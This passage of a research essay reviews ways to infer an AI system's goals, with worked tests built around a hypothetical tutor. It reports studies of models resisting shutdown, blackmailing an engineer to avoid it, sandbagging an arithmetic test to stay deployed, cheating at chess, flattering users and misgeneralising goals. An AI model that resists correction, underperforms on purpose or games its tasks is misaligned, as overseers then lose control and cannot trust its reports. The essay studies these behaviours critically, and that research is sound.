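| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly fell as the goal grew, although it rose slightly at the end. Many policies do well at an easy task, so success at one is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. The searched score stayed high because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted that policy better than the actual reward did. The search can miss the best function, which is presumably why it found a score of only 34.3 in the first row.

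In the other experiment, the policies made random moves at a fixed rate. Between rates of 10% and 50%, MEG for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2, and the searched score fell from 26.1 to 2.9. Both were close to zero by 70%.

The drop from 37.8 for a perfect policy to 2.4 for one with 10% random moves is surprisingly large. This is probably because MEG models agents as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies were as likely to move randomly next to the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues model agents that make mistakes regardless of the consequences, so their method would probably have fitted the same policies much better. How goal-directed a system appears therefore depends partly on how the observer expects agents to fail.

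A real tutor would be much harder to measure than these policies. Researchers can't compute MEG from chat logs alone, because they need to know what would happen under other policies. The calculation may also be infeasible for a large system. Researchers must then choose which outcomes to consider. If they allow utility functions over the tutor's own text, any model that always gives the same reply to the same message gets the maximum score, because one of those functions rewards the replies it gives. This is the trivial goal of doing what it does, as with Zerilli's risk-scoring network. If they leave out the outcome the tutor is steering towards, the score may be misleadingly low.

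### Whether the scores describe the system

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their examples involve a mouse that may or may not want cheese. If there is no cheese in the maze, no route is better than any other, so we can't tell looking for cheese from wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every choice is again equally good. These examples are weak objections to MEG, which gives a score of zero when no choice makes any difference to utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the result for the black hole depends on how we model the situation, for instance whether being swallowed on the left and on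 the right count as different outcomes.

Their point about the precision of goals is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. A tutor may likewise want its students to understand algebra, to pass Friday's quiz, or to pass it by a certain margin. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the behaviour we have seen so far will often fit the goal with or without it.

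They also object that the usual models describe one agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to anticipate the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Tutoring is somewhat similar, because a student may discover that several wrong guesses in a row produce a bigger hint, and a tutor may learn to recognise the trick.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence about other ways of examining a network, since very different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how systems behave in realistic simulations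 with other agents, though they accept that the scores can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

They think Dennett's followers are in a particularly awkward position, because relying on the intentional stance, which allows several equally valid interpretations of the same behaviour, already means giving up on objective measurement.

A follower of Dennett can best reply by accepting that the scores describe a relation but denying that this makes them subjective. Whether sugar dissolves depends on the liquid, but it is still a fact about sugar that it dissolves in water. Similarly, once we fix the outcomes, the utility function and the situations, the tutor that picks the useful problem 90% of the time scores 0.37 no matter who does the calculation. A tutor that chooses at random scores zero for every utility function, so an observer can't find a goal there just by looking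 for one. Dennett thinks that talk of beliefs and desires describes patterns, and some systems have patterns that others lack.

This reply seems right about any single score, but it leaves open which goal to call the tutor's purpose when several predict its behaviour well. Dennett's follower can say that two goals don't differ in any way that matters if they would predict equally well in every situation, but that is a much stronger condition than predicting equally well so far. MEG covers only the situations in which researchers measured the system, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal would keep predicting the system's behaviour when conditions change, while a spurious one would not. If learning and renewals both predict a tutor's hints, a school has to find a case in which the two goals call for different hints to tell which one is the tutor's purpose.

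## How experiments tell rival purposes apart

A school could watch its tutor help a thousand cheerful, hard-working students without finding such a case. A tutor that aims at learning would give these students good hints, but so would a tutor that aims at approval, because students like these enjoy good hints. Each observation changes the odds between the two aims as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the behaviour if the tutor aims at learning) / (probability if it aims at approval)

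If a tutor aiming at learning and a tutor aiming at approval are each 90% likely to give a hint, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and even ten thousand hints don't change the odds between the two aims. If the tutor aiming at learning would do something 90% of the time in a given situation, and the tutor aiming at approval only 20% of the time, seeing it once multiplies the odds in favour of learning by 4.5. Seeing it on three independent occasions multiplies them by about 91. A situation in which two candidate purposes predict different behaviour is called a discriminating test.

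Approval is a serious rival to learning as the purpose here. CSET's *Why do AI systems misbehave?* recounts how changes to ChatGPT's later training in April 2025 made it more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with people), and OpenAI had to undo them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback learned to persuade the people judging their answers, but did not give correct answers more often.

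### A test for the tutor

Suppose a student has just made a wrong step in an equation. We first list possible explanations for what the tutor does next, including some that involve no purpose, such as failing to notice the mistake. Then we look for a situation where these explanations predict different behaviour. For example, we could have the student say at the start either that corrections are discouraging or that they are welcome. We keep everything else the same and count how often the tutor accepts the wrong step as correct.

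| Explanation | Wrong steps the tutor accepts |
|---|---|
| It aims at learning | Few from either student |
| It aims at approval | More from the student who dislikes corrections |
| It can't recognise the mistake | Many from both students, and many when it only has to mark the step |
| It follows a written instruction to be encouraging | Many from both students, but few once we remove the instruction |

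We should write the predictions down before running the test. Otherwise, if the tutor lets the discouraged student's mistakes stand, someone can say that it was protecting the student's motivation, which helps learning in the long run. One can reconcile nearly any result with the aim of helping students learn in this way. A stricter prediction is that a tutor with this aim will accept at most 5% of either student's wrong steps.

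We also have to check that the tutor can behave either way. If it misses the same mistakes when marking a worksheet, its silence with a student is no evidence about its aims. Finally, the two students should differ in only one respect. If the discouraged student also made subtler mistakes, we couldn't tell which difference mattered.

In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya describe a tutoring scenario that shows how easily a test can fail to tell rival purposes apart. They told GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, to give hints but not answers. A student then claimed that, because of a bug, the model had already revealed the answer and should do so again. The model almost always refused. Gerson and Aditya present this as a poor setting for studying motives because the refusals have one obvious explanation, that the model was following its instructions, and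 the reasoning it wrote before replying supports that explanation.

The tutor's refusal to give a full solution is some evidence that it does not aim to please the student. But a tutor that aims to help students learn and a tutor that aims to follow instructions would both refuse. To tell these two apart, we would need a case where the student would learn more from a full solution, perhaps after ten failed attempts, but the instruction still forbids giving one.

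### Devaluing the outcome

Psychologists have had the same problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food, or because pressing has become automatic in that box. As long as the food is good, both explanations predict frequent pressing. Adams and Dickinson told them apart in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) by making the food unattractive, a method now called outcome devaluation.

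In one experiment, researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of whether they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by pairing the food with an injection that makes the rat ill (Bouton, 2021, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*). When both groups got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced any food. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

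Each part of this design excludes a rival explanation. Both groups had an aversion, so having been ill doesn't explain the difference. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The experimenters also withheld the food. If pressing had still produced it, the rats could have stopped simply because the result was now nasty. Instead, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

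Rats can also fail the test. After enough training, some keep pressing for a pellet that they would refuse to eat, which psychologists call a habit. The training procedure also matters. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit under one common procedure, but that rats were still pressing for the sake of the food after roughly 1,054 when a tone signalled that food was available. They formed a habit when every tone led to food, but not when only half of the tones did. Researchers still use the test. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on a different one.

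A comparable test for the tutor would check whether it still holds back answers when the user doesn't need to learn. For example, a user could tell it that she is a teacher checking an answer key. If it still gives her hints, hinting looks like a habit. If it gives her the solution, as the tutor in the earlier example did, its hints seem to depend on having someone to teach. Only the first reply should count, because later ones might be a response to her irritation.

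The comparison with the rats is inexact because an aversion changes what the rat wants, whereas a message changes only what the tutor has been told. The tutor's training may simply have taught it to obey teachers. We could check this by having a teacher ask for the solution to a problem she is trying to learn to solve herself.

The rat's habit exists only because pressing used to bring food, so getting food is still its selected function. An AI tutor might likewise flatter students because raters once rewarded flattery, and keep doing so when nothing depends on anyone's approval. Devaluation would then show that the tutor isn't pursuing approval, even though training selected its flattery for winning approval.

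### Moving the coin

The best-known test for telling apart rival accounts of a trained AI system's purpose used a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right required the same moves in every level.

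When the coin appeared in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The reward was specified correctly, since it had always been for reaching the coin.

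Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. When just 2% of levels had a displaced coin, agents ran past it far less often, and larger shares reduced the failures further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level could still find coins anywhere.

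An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so the failure rate needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the standard agent collected 59.13% of the displaced coins, which would look like partial success if a baseline agent hadn't collected 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from the standard agent getting stuck less often and avoiding monsters and lava better.

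Besides "get the coin" and "go right", the agent's goal might also have been to reach the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. Yet the agent's own estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, so its estimates and its behaviour suggested different goals. The result counts against the wall as the goal, but an agent trying to get as far as possible from its starting point would have done the same.

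A system can take a wrong turn because it lacks ability as well as because it has the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues separated these two kinds of failure by applying Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to artificial paths on a grid. They found a probability of more than 0.999 that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the wrong place. The probability was about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random because the system had only memorised one route.

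The researchers could run these experiments because they knew which two goals they wanted to separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels that separate the intended goal from a rival, and studies a training method that doesn't require anyone to identify them in advance. The method still assumes that such levels are available during training and that the reward is reliable in them. Developers who have no such levels before release need a different method, as would a tutoring company whose test students are all polite and never ask for flattery.

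Language models can misgeneralise too. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises a test of Gopher, a DeepMind language model that had learned to evaluate algebraic expressions by asking for the values of unknown variables. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a redundant question before answering. Its earlier questions were therefore as consistent with a simpler rule of asking something first as with an attempt to get missing information. A tutor's probing questions might follow the same rule, which we could test by giving the tutor a student who has already explained every step correctly.

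### Lack of ability and lack of aim

A tutor that overlooks a mistake may be unable to find it or may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these possibilities by testing a model's abilities on small tasks, predicting how well it could do on a larger task that combines them, and comparing the prediction with what it did. Their measure is

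goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model reaches 16.5 cm. With its measuring ability, it could reach 17 cm. Its score is the gain it made over random choices divided by the gain it could have made, or (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A perfect tower might be 18 cm, but the score doesn't penalize the model for missing a height it can't reach. MEG, by contrast, doesn't correct for what a system is able to do.

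The tasks used three to five simulated blocks. A model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of around 10%, so a good estimate required several. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only for the height of a single block, to find out how accurately it could measure. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a model that made errors of that size and always picked the blocks it had estimated to be tallest.

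Most of the eight models did worse than their abilities allowed. All of them took fewer measurements when they needed the block heights for a larger task than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Its towers were not the best possible. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the other models when they also had to work out which arrangement to build.

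Conversely, on a task that involved planning and building, no model was perfect, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high scores because they did nearly as well as they could. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it remained well below its predicted best.

The method depends on the small tasks revealing a model's full ability. If a model already falls short of its ability when it measures a single block, the researchers will underestimate what it can do, and its score on the larger task will be too high. The models must also work out how the small tasks fit together, and several needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the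 results of their actions. All the models they tested are now old, so the method is of more interest than the scores. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests ability first, then changes the environment to see whether the agent still pursues its goal.

An equivalent test for the tutor compares the mistakes it finds when marking worksheets with those it points out to students. If it finds 95 out of 100 on paper and mentions 70 in conversation, inability explains at most a few of the 30 it leaves out. But we can't tell from the gap what the tutor was aiming at instead. Everitt and colleagues tested only for the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A tutor that skips mistakes could be trying either to save words or to win approval.

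### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes did so even after an instruction to allow it. Researchers disagreed about why. One explanation, much more alarming than the other, was that the models were trying to preserve themselves. The other was that they had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority.

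Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the company's interpretability team varied the instructions in a similar setting. The results for the Gemini 2.5 Pro model, from 1,000 runs of each version, were these:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown announced before the task is finished | 7% |
| The same, with an earlier instruction to comply | 84% |
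| The same, with compliance given priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The team counted any delay, including attempts to hand in answers early, as a failure to comply, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs of each version. Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. When the Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own.

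The last row of the table is the best evidence against self-preservation. A model that resisted in order to survive would have as much reason to resist after finishing the problems as before, while one that resisted only to finish them would have no reason left. The rewording is less informative because it made the order stronger as well as clearer. A model might obey a stronger order even if it had a goal of self-preservation, just as an employee who badly wants to keep a job will usually still leave when told plainly to go.

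The warning about replacement could have revealed a mild preference for survival, but the team added it only where the model already complied every time. It would have been a better test in the version with 84% compliance, where a weak motive could have changed whether the model complied. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference remains possible, and concludes only that this setting provides little evidence of one. The models may also have suspected that the shutdown was part of a puzzle.

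In the comments on the post, a critic accepted the data but rejected ambiguity as the explanation. The critic thought the models had worked out that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing, and gave more weight to explicit instructions when they had them. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any task, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might be useful. A member of the team replied that a model that resists because a shutdown would interrupt its current task is different from one that training has made inclined to preserve itself in general. The results fit the narrower explanation and give no reason to add the general one. The critic answered that the narrower reasoning had been the concern from the start.

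The two sides largely agree about what the models did in this experiment, but disagree about what models will do with other tasks and longer plans. To settle that, researchers would have to vary the task and how much a shutdown interferes with it, while keeping the instructions equally clear, rather than reword the same instructions again.

Gerson and Aditya favour the ambiguity explanation and report a similar result. In their experiment, models read a document stating that scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would prevent their deployment. DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6%. After a revision meant to clarify what the user wanted, the figures fell to 4.2% and 0%. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion fully explained the low scores.

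That conclusion seems too strong, because the revision also moved the warning to the bottom of a longer document and added a note suggesting that models would not see it. R1 may have understood the task better or paid less attention to the threat. *Why did my model do that?* recommends such changes as the most effective way to check a hypothesis, but it also raises this general difficulty: it is hard to know what a change has altered.

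### Standards of evidence

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object to much of the research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals that people don't want them to have. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Much of the time, Nim otherwise seemed to sign more or less at random until food arrived.

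Summerfield and colleagues find four faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of hypotheses and control conditions, unclear theory, and exaggerated interpretation. They recommend reporting how often a behaviour occurs and in what circumstances, comparing it with a control, and stating what would count as evidence for the theory. They also recommend testing separately whether a model *can* do something and whether it *tends* to. Words like "pretending" need more justification than a resemblance between a model's output and what a pretender would say.

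Mistakes alone don't show that a model has a bad motive, because every model makes some. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves, which might just have been bad moves, as possible attempts to confuse the opponent. Similarly, if the tutor occasionally fails to correct a student, that isn't a sign that it aims at approval unless it fails more often when approval is at stake.

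An ordinary result can also seem alarming because of the story around it. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. Nobody would worry if it wavered between the two, yet some shutdown experiments have the same structure. The comparison is a useful check on how researchers describe a result, but a model might treat a shutdown differently from a dessert. Testing the model in both scenarios would be a good way to find out.

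Some people would accept weaker evidence because the possible harm is so great. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of an outcome shouldn't affect how we assess the evidence for it. They seem right about what to believe, but a developer can reasonably restrict a model as a precaution, based on a suspicion far too weak to publish as a finding.

Their colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute have since tried to meet these standards on a large scale. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) registered their plan in advance and varied 12 factors independently in 11 simulated workplaces. They tested 23 language models in more than 600,000 runs and counted how often the models did something that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. Six factors, such as whether the misbehaviour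 would achieve anything, were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model that misbehaves to reach a goal. The other six, such as the date or an explicit instruction to behave well, don't change what the model could gain.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured each factor by how much it multiplied the odds of misbehaviour. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or 33% to about 50%. This lets them compare effects on rare and common behaviour, where differences in percentage points would be misleading.

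Järviniemi and colleagues also had to avoid a mistake called circular analysis. The models typically never misbehaved in the first versions of the scenarios, so the researchers changed the scenarios until some did. Suppose someone keeps rewriting a scenario that threatens the model until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the other details were chosen to produce it in that exact scenario. The researchers therefore tested their changes on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. Someone who keeps adjusting an imaginary student until the tutor flatters her should take the same precaution before concluding that it flatters her to win her approval.

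In the UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, strategic and non-strategic factors explained the models' behaviour about equally well. Giving a model an explicit goal changed the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, as did implying that the people in the scenario had different goals. Instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of also had a large effect. More capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicting goals, but the models varied a lot. A different choice of 12 factors could have changed the even split between strategic and non-strategic factors.

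The UK AI Security Institute takes the results as support for the view that earlier misbehaviour partly reflected genuine misalignment, meaning goals at odds with those of the people in charge. The models responded to incentives as this view predicts. But the institute acknowledges that a conflict of goals might have this effect simply by drawing the model's attention to an opportunity to misbehave. To test that, researchers could mention the opportunity equally clearly with and without the conflict.

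Nobody can look up a model's true motive, so *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, relies on several independent experiments pointing to the same explanation. Its investigators read a model's written reasoning for hypotheses, then test them by changing the environment. They conclude that Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model from China, takes shortcuts because it is disposed towards less effort. They also looked for signs that Kimi believes these shortcuts go against the user's wishes. They found none, but there were too many other possible explanations for them to be confident that it has no such belief.

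## How well the training task explains a model's errors

Researchers who test for motives usually start with something a model has done and look for the aim behind it. They can also start with the training task, work out which mistakes it should produce, and check whether the model makes them. If it does, they have learned something about the model without examining its internals.

### Errors expected from next-word prediction

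The best-known attempt, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), uses a method from biology and cognitive science, where researchers often explain an ability by the problem it developed to solve. For example, Clark's nutcracker, which buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on buried food. Language models were trained to predict the next word of Internet text, a task known as autoregression, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues expected this training to affect the models' performance even on tasks that seem to have nothing to do with word prediction.

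Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Anyone who knows the method can decode a strange message as easily as an ordinary one, and a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3. McCoy and colleagues nonetheless made three predictions about models:

- They do better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal complexity.
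- They do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.
- They sometimes do better when the input is a likely piece of text, but this matters less.

The first prediction rests on practice, since the training text contains more examples of common tasks. The second comes from Bayes' rule, by which the best output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

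For a cipher, the first factor is how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second is how likely the message is as ordinary English. A model that had mastered the cipher would set the first factor to zero for every message except the right one, so the second wouldn't matter. But if the message is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", a model that has only partly learned the cipher might rate "owl" as fitting the coded text a hundred times better than "own", while "own" is a thousand times more likely in that sentence. The product then favours "own", the wrong word, by ten to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that this calculation describes the problem models have to solve, not that models carry it out.

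GPT-4 did write "own". The sentence came from a test in which the researchers changed one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences to a similar but implausible one. Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the original sentence more often than the correct, altered one. This is probably the study's best evidence, because the theory predicted both that the models would go wrong and which wrong answer they would give.

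The effects were often large. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Common task or likely answer | Rare task or unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 82% with a shift of 1 | 2% with a shift of 2 |
| Sort a list of words | 80% in alphabetical order | 32% in reverse alphabetical order |
| Calculate a linear function | 33% for (9/5)*x* + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit | 0% for (7/5)*x* + 31 |
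| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% for ordinary sentences | 13% for jumbled words |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | 97% when the result is an ordinary sentence | 53% when the result is jumbled words |

Some of the rare tasks may also be harder in themselves, since most people find it harder to sort words backwards. McCoy and colleagues tested this possibility with numbers. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending numerical order appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending. If frequency explains the errors, GPT-4 should have little extra trouble sorting numbers in descending order. It scored 80% on that task, compared with 82% in ascending order.

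Another result fits this explanation less well. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in the same sample, because people on web forums use it to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample. They may well be right, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training text.

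The researchers also chose tasks on which they expected models to fail. These tasks suit their limited claim that some cases are harder for a model than others, but the error rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The theory suggests that an AI tutor will sometimes misread a student's unusual but correct step as the usual one.

### What remains in newer models

OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, which made it a natural next test. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version some of the same tasks. On shift ciphers, it decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely, so it was still more accurate when the correct answer was likely.

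The gap in o1's performance between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. Given lists in which every word began with *i*, o1 was clearly better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. Sometimes o1 did about as well on the rare task but wrote more reasoning. For example, it scored 100% at making acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters, but wrote far more reasoning for the second letters.

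McCoy and colleagues regard both the improvement and the remaining gap as consistent with their approach. Developers trained o1 to reason, so it should do well, and they presumably also trained it to predict words, so it should still show traces of that training. But these two premises would have fitted almost any result. If the gap had vanished, the training in reasoning would have explained that too. The follow-up is therefore a good measurement of how much of the effect remained in 2024, but a weak test of the theory.

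Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the full set of tasks on the strongest models of 2026. Those models would probably make too few mistakes on the original versions to show a pattern. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) breaks down results by shift, but for older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Prompts that set out a strategy helped these models most with the rarer shifts, possibly because the prompts included instructions for when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet.

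Stronger models need tests that can keep getting harder. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan have a model count repeated symbols until it fails. This test could easily be adapted to check whether current models still prefer common numbers, as GPT-4 did when it counted 30 letters correctly but reported 29 letters as 30. Tests can also use invented problems to avoid familiar material. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that popular models did worse than simple statistical baselines on randomly generated language problems. But its results can't easily separate the influence of word prediction from a more general weakness with new tasks.

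*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) provides better evidence that frequency itself makes the difference. The researchers added examples of particular tasks, such as addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock, to a language model's training text. They chose how often each task appeared, so they didn't have to guess what was in the text. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. This may also partly explain why newer models handle rare tasks better.

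In *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (September 2026) found a related pattern of errors in some of the strongest current models. They gave 28 models the atomic coordinates of different shapes that a molecule can take and asked them to rank the shapes by stability. Hydrogen bonds, a type of attraction that chemists describe often and precisely, usually make a shape more stable. In 715 of 805 pairs of shapes with different numbers of hydrogen bonds, the shape with more bonds was more stable, and many recent models ranked nearly all of those 715 pairs correctly. In the other 90 pairs, the same models tended to get the order backwards. Even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put only about 14% of those 90 pairs in the right order, a score of −0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random.

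Semakin and colleagues conclude that the models have inherited the blind spots of scientific writing. The shortcut of counting hydrogen bonds doesn't show this by itself, because it gives the right order in 89% of the pairs, and a system trained only on measurements might have picked up the same rule. Better evidence comes from pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, where models generally did best on the molecules whose rankings they explained by hydrogen bonding. That is still a correlation, and the researchers arrived at their explanation after seeing the results. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also did unusually well on molecules where hydrogen bonds hardly came up.

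The influence of word prediction now seems limited to cases hard enough to leave a model unsure. The Bayesian argument roughly implies this, since the likelihood of the answer matters only when the model hasn't worked out what the input requires.

### Why models make things up

Another explanation of this kind concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

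Their explanation of how pretraining causes such errors begins with an easier job than writing, which is to judge whether a statement is valid. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and use the model as a judge, so that a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If *m* is the share of statements that this judge gets wrong, then

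error rate ≥ 2*m* − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model's statements are false. |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and the threshold is 1 / |E|. The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold with their share of the training text.

For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V| / |E| is about 0.003. If the judge misclassifies 20% of statements, the model's error rate must be at least 39.7% minus δ. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities. A model trained on error-free text can therefore still write falsehoods.

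The argument also applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This prediction builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far.

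What counts as an error depends on the framework. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that the documents' source could produce, whether or not it is true. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all the training text is valid, and argue that real text, which is not all valid, should lead to even more errors.

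Pretraining doesn't make hallucination inevitable in the finished product. Developers could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think that models keep guessing after further training because most tests reward it. Suppose a tutor has a 10% chance of guessing a minor mathematician's birthday correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess is worth

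0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

and the tutor does better to admit ignorance. More generally, a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*) makes an answer worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *t*. A penalty of 3 points corresponds to 75%. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most. They propose that the established tests state a penalty in their instructions.

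The arithmetic shows what a test-taker who wants points should do, but not that these tests cause models to bluff. That also depends on how strongly developers train and select their models for high scores. A direct experiment would be to train two copies of a tutor in the same way, except that only one loses points for wrong answers. If both bluffed equally often on questions they hadn't practised, that would count against the explanation.

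### Training on cases like the test

Developers know exactly which task they set in the last stages of training, but that task can be a poor guide to the model's function. In an experiment at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026, *Teaching Claude Why*) tried to stop the company's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where earlier versions had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resists the temptation to misbehave. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%, but when the training examples also gave good reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%.

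However, training on these scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other situations. A different set of examples, in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, did as well on the test with about 1/28 as much text, and did better on an audit. These examples were much less like the test, because the user, not the AI, had to decide what to do.

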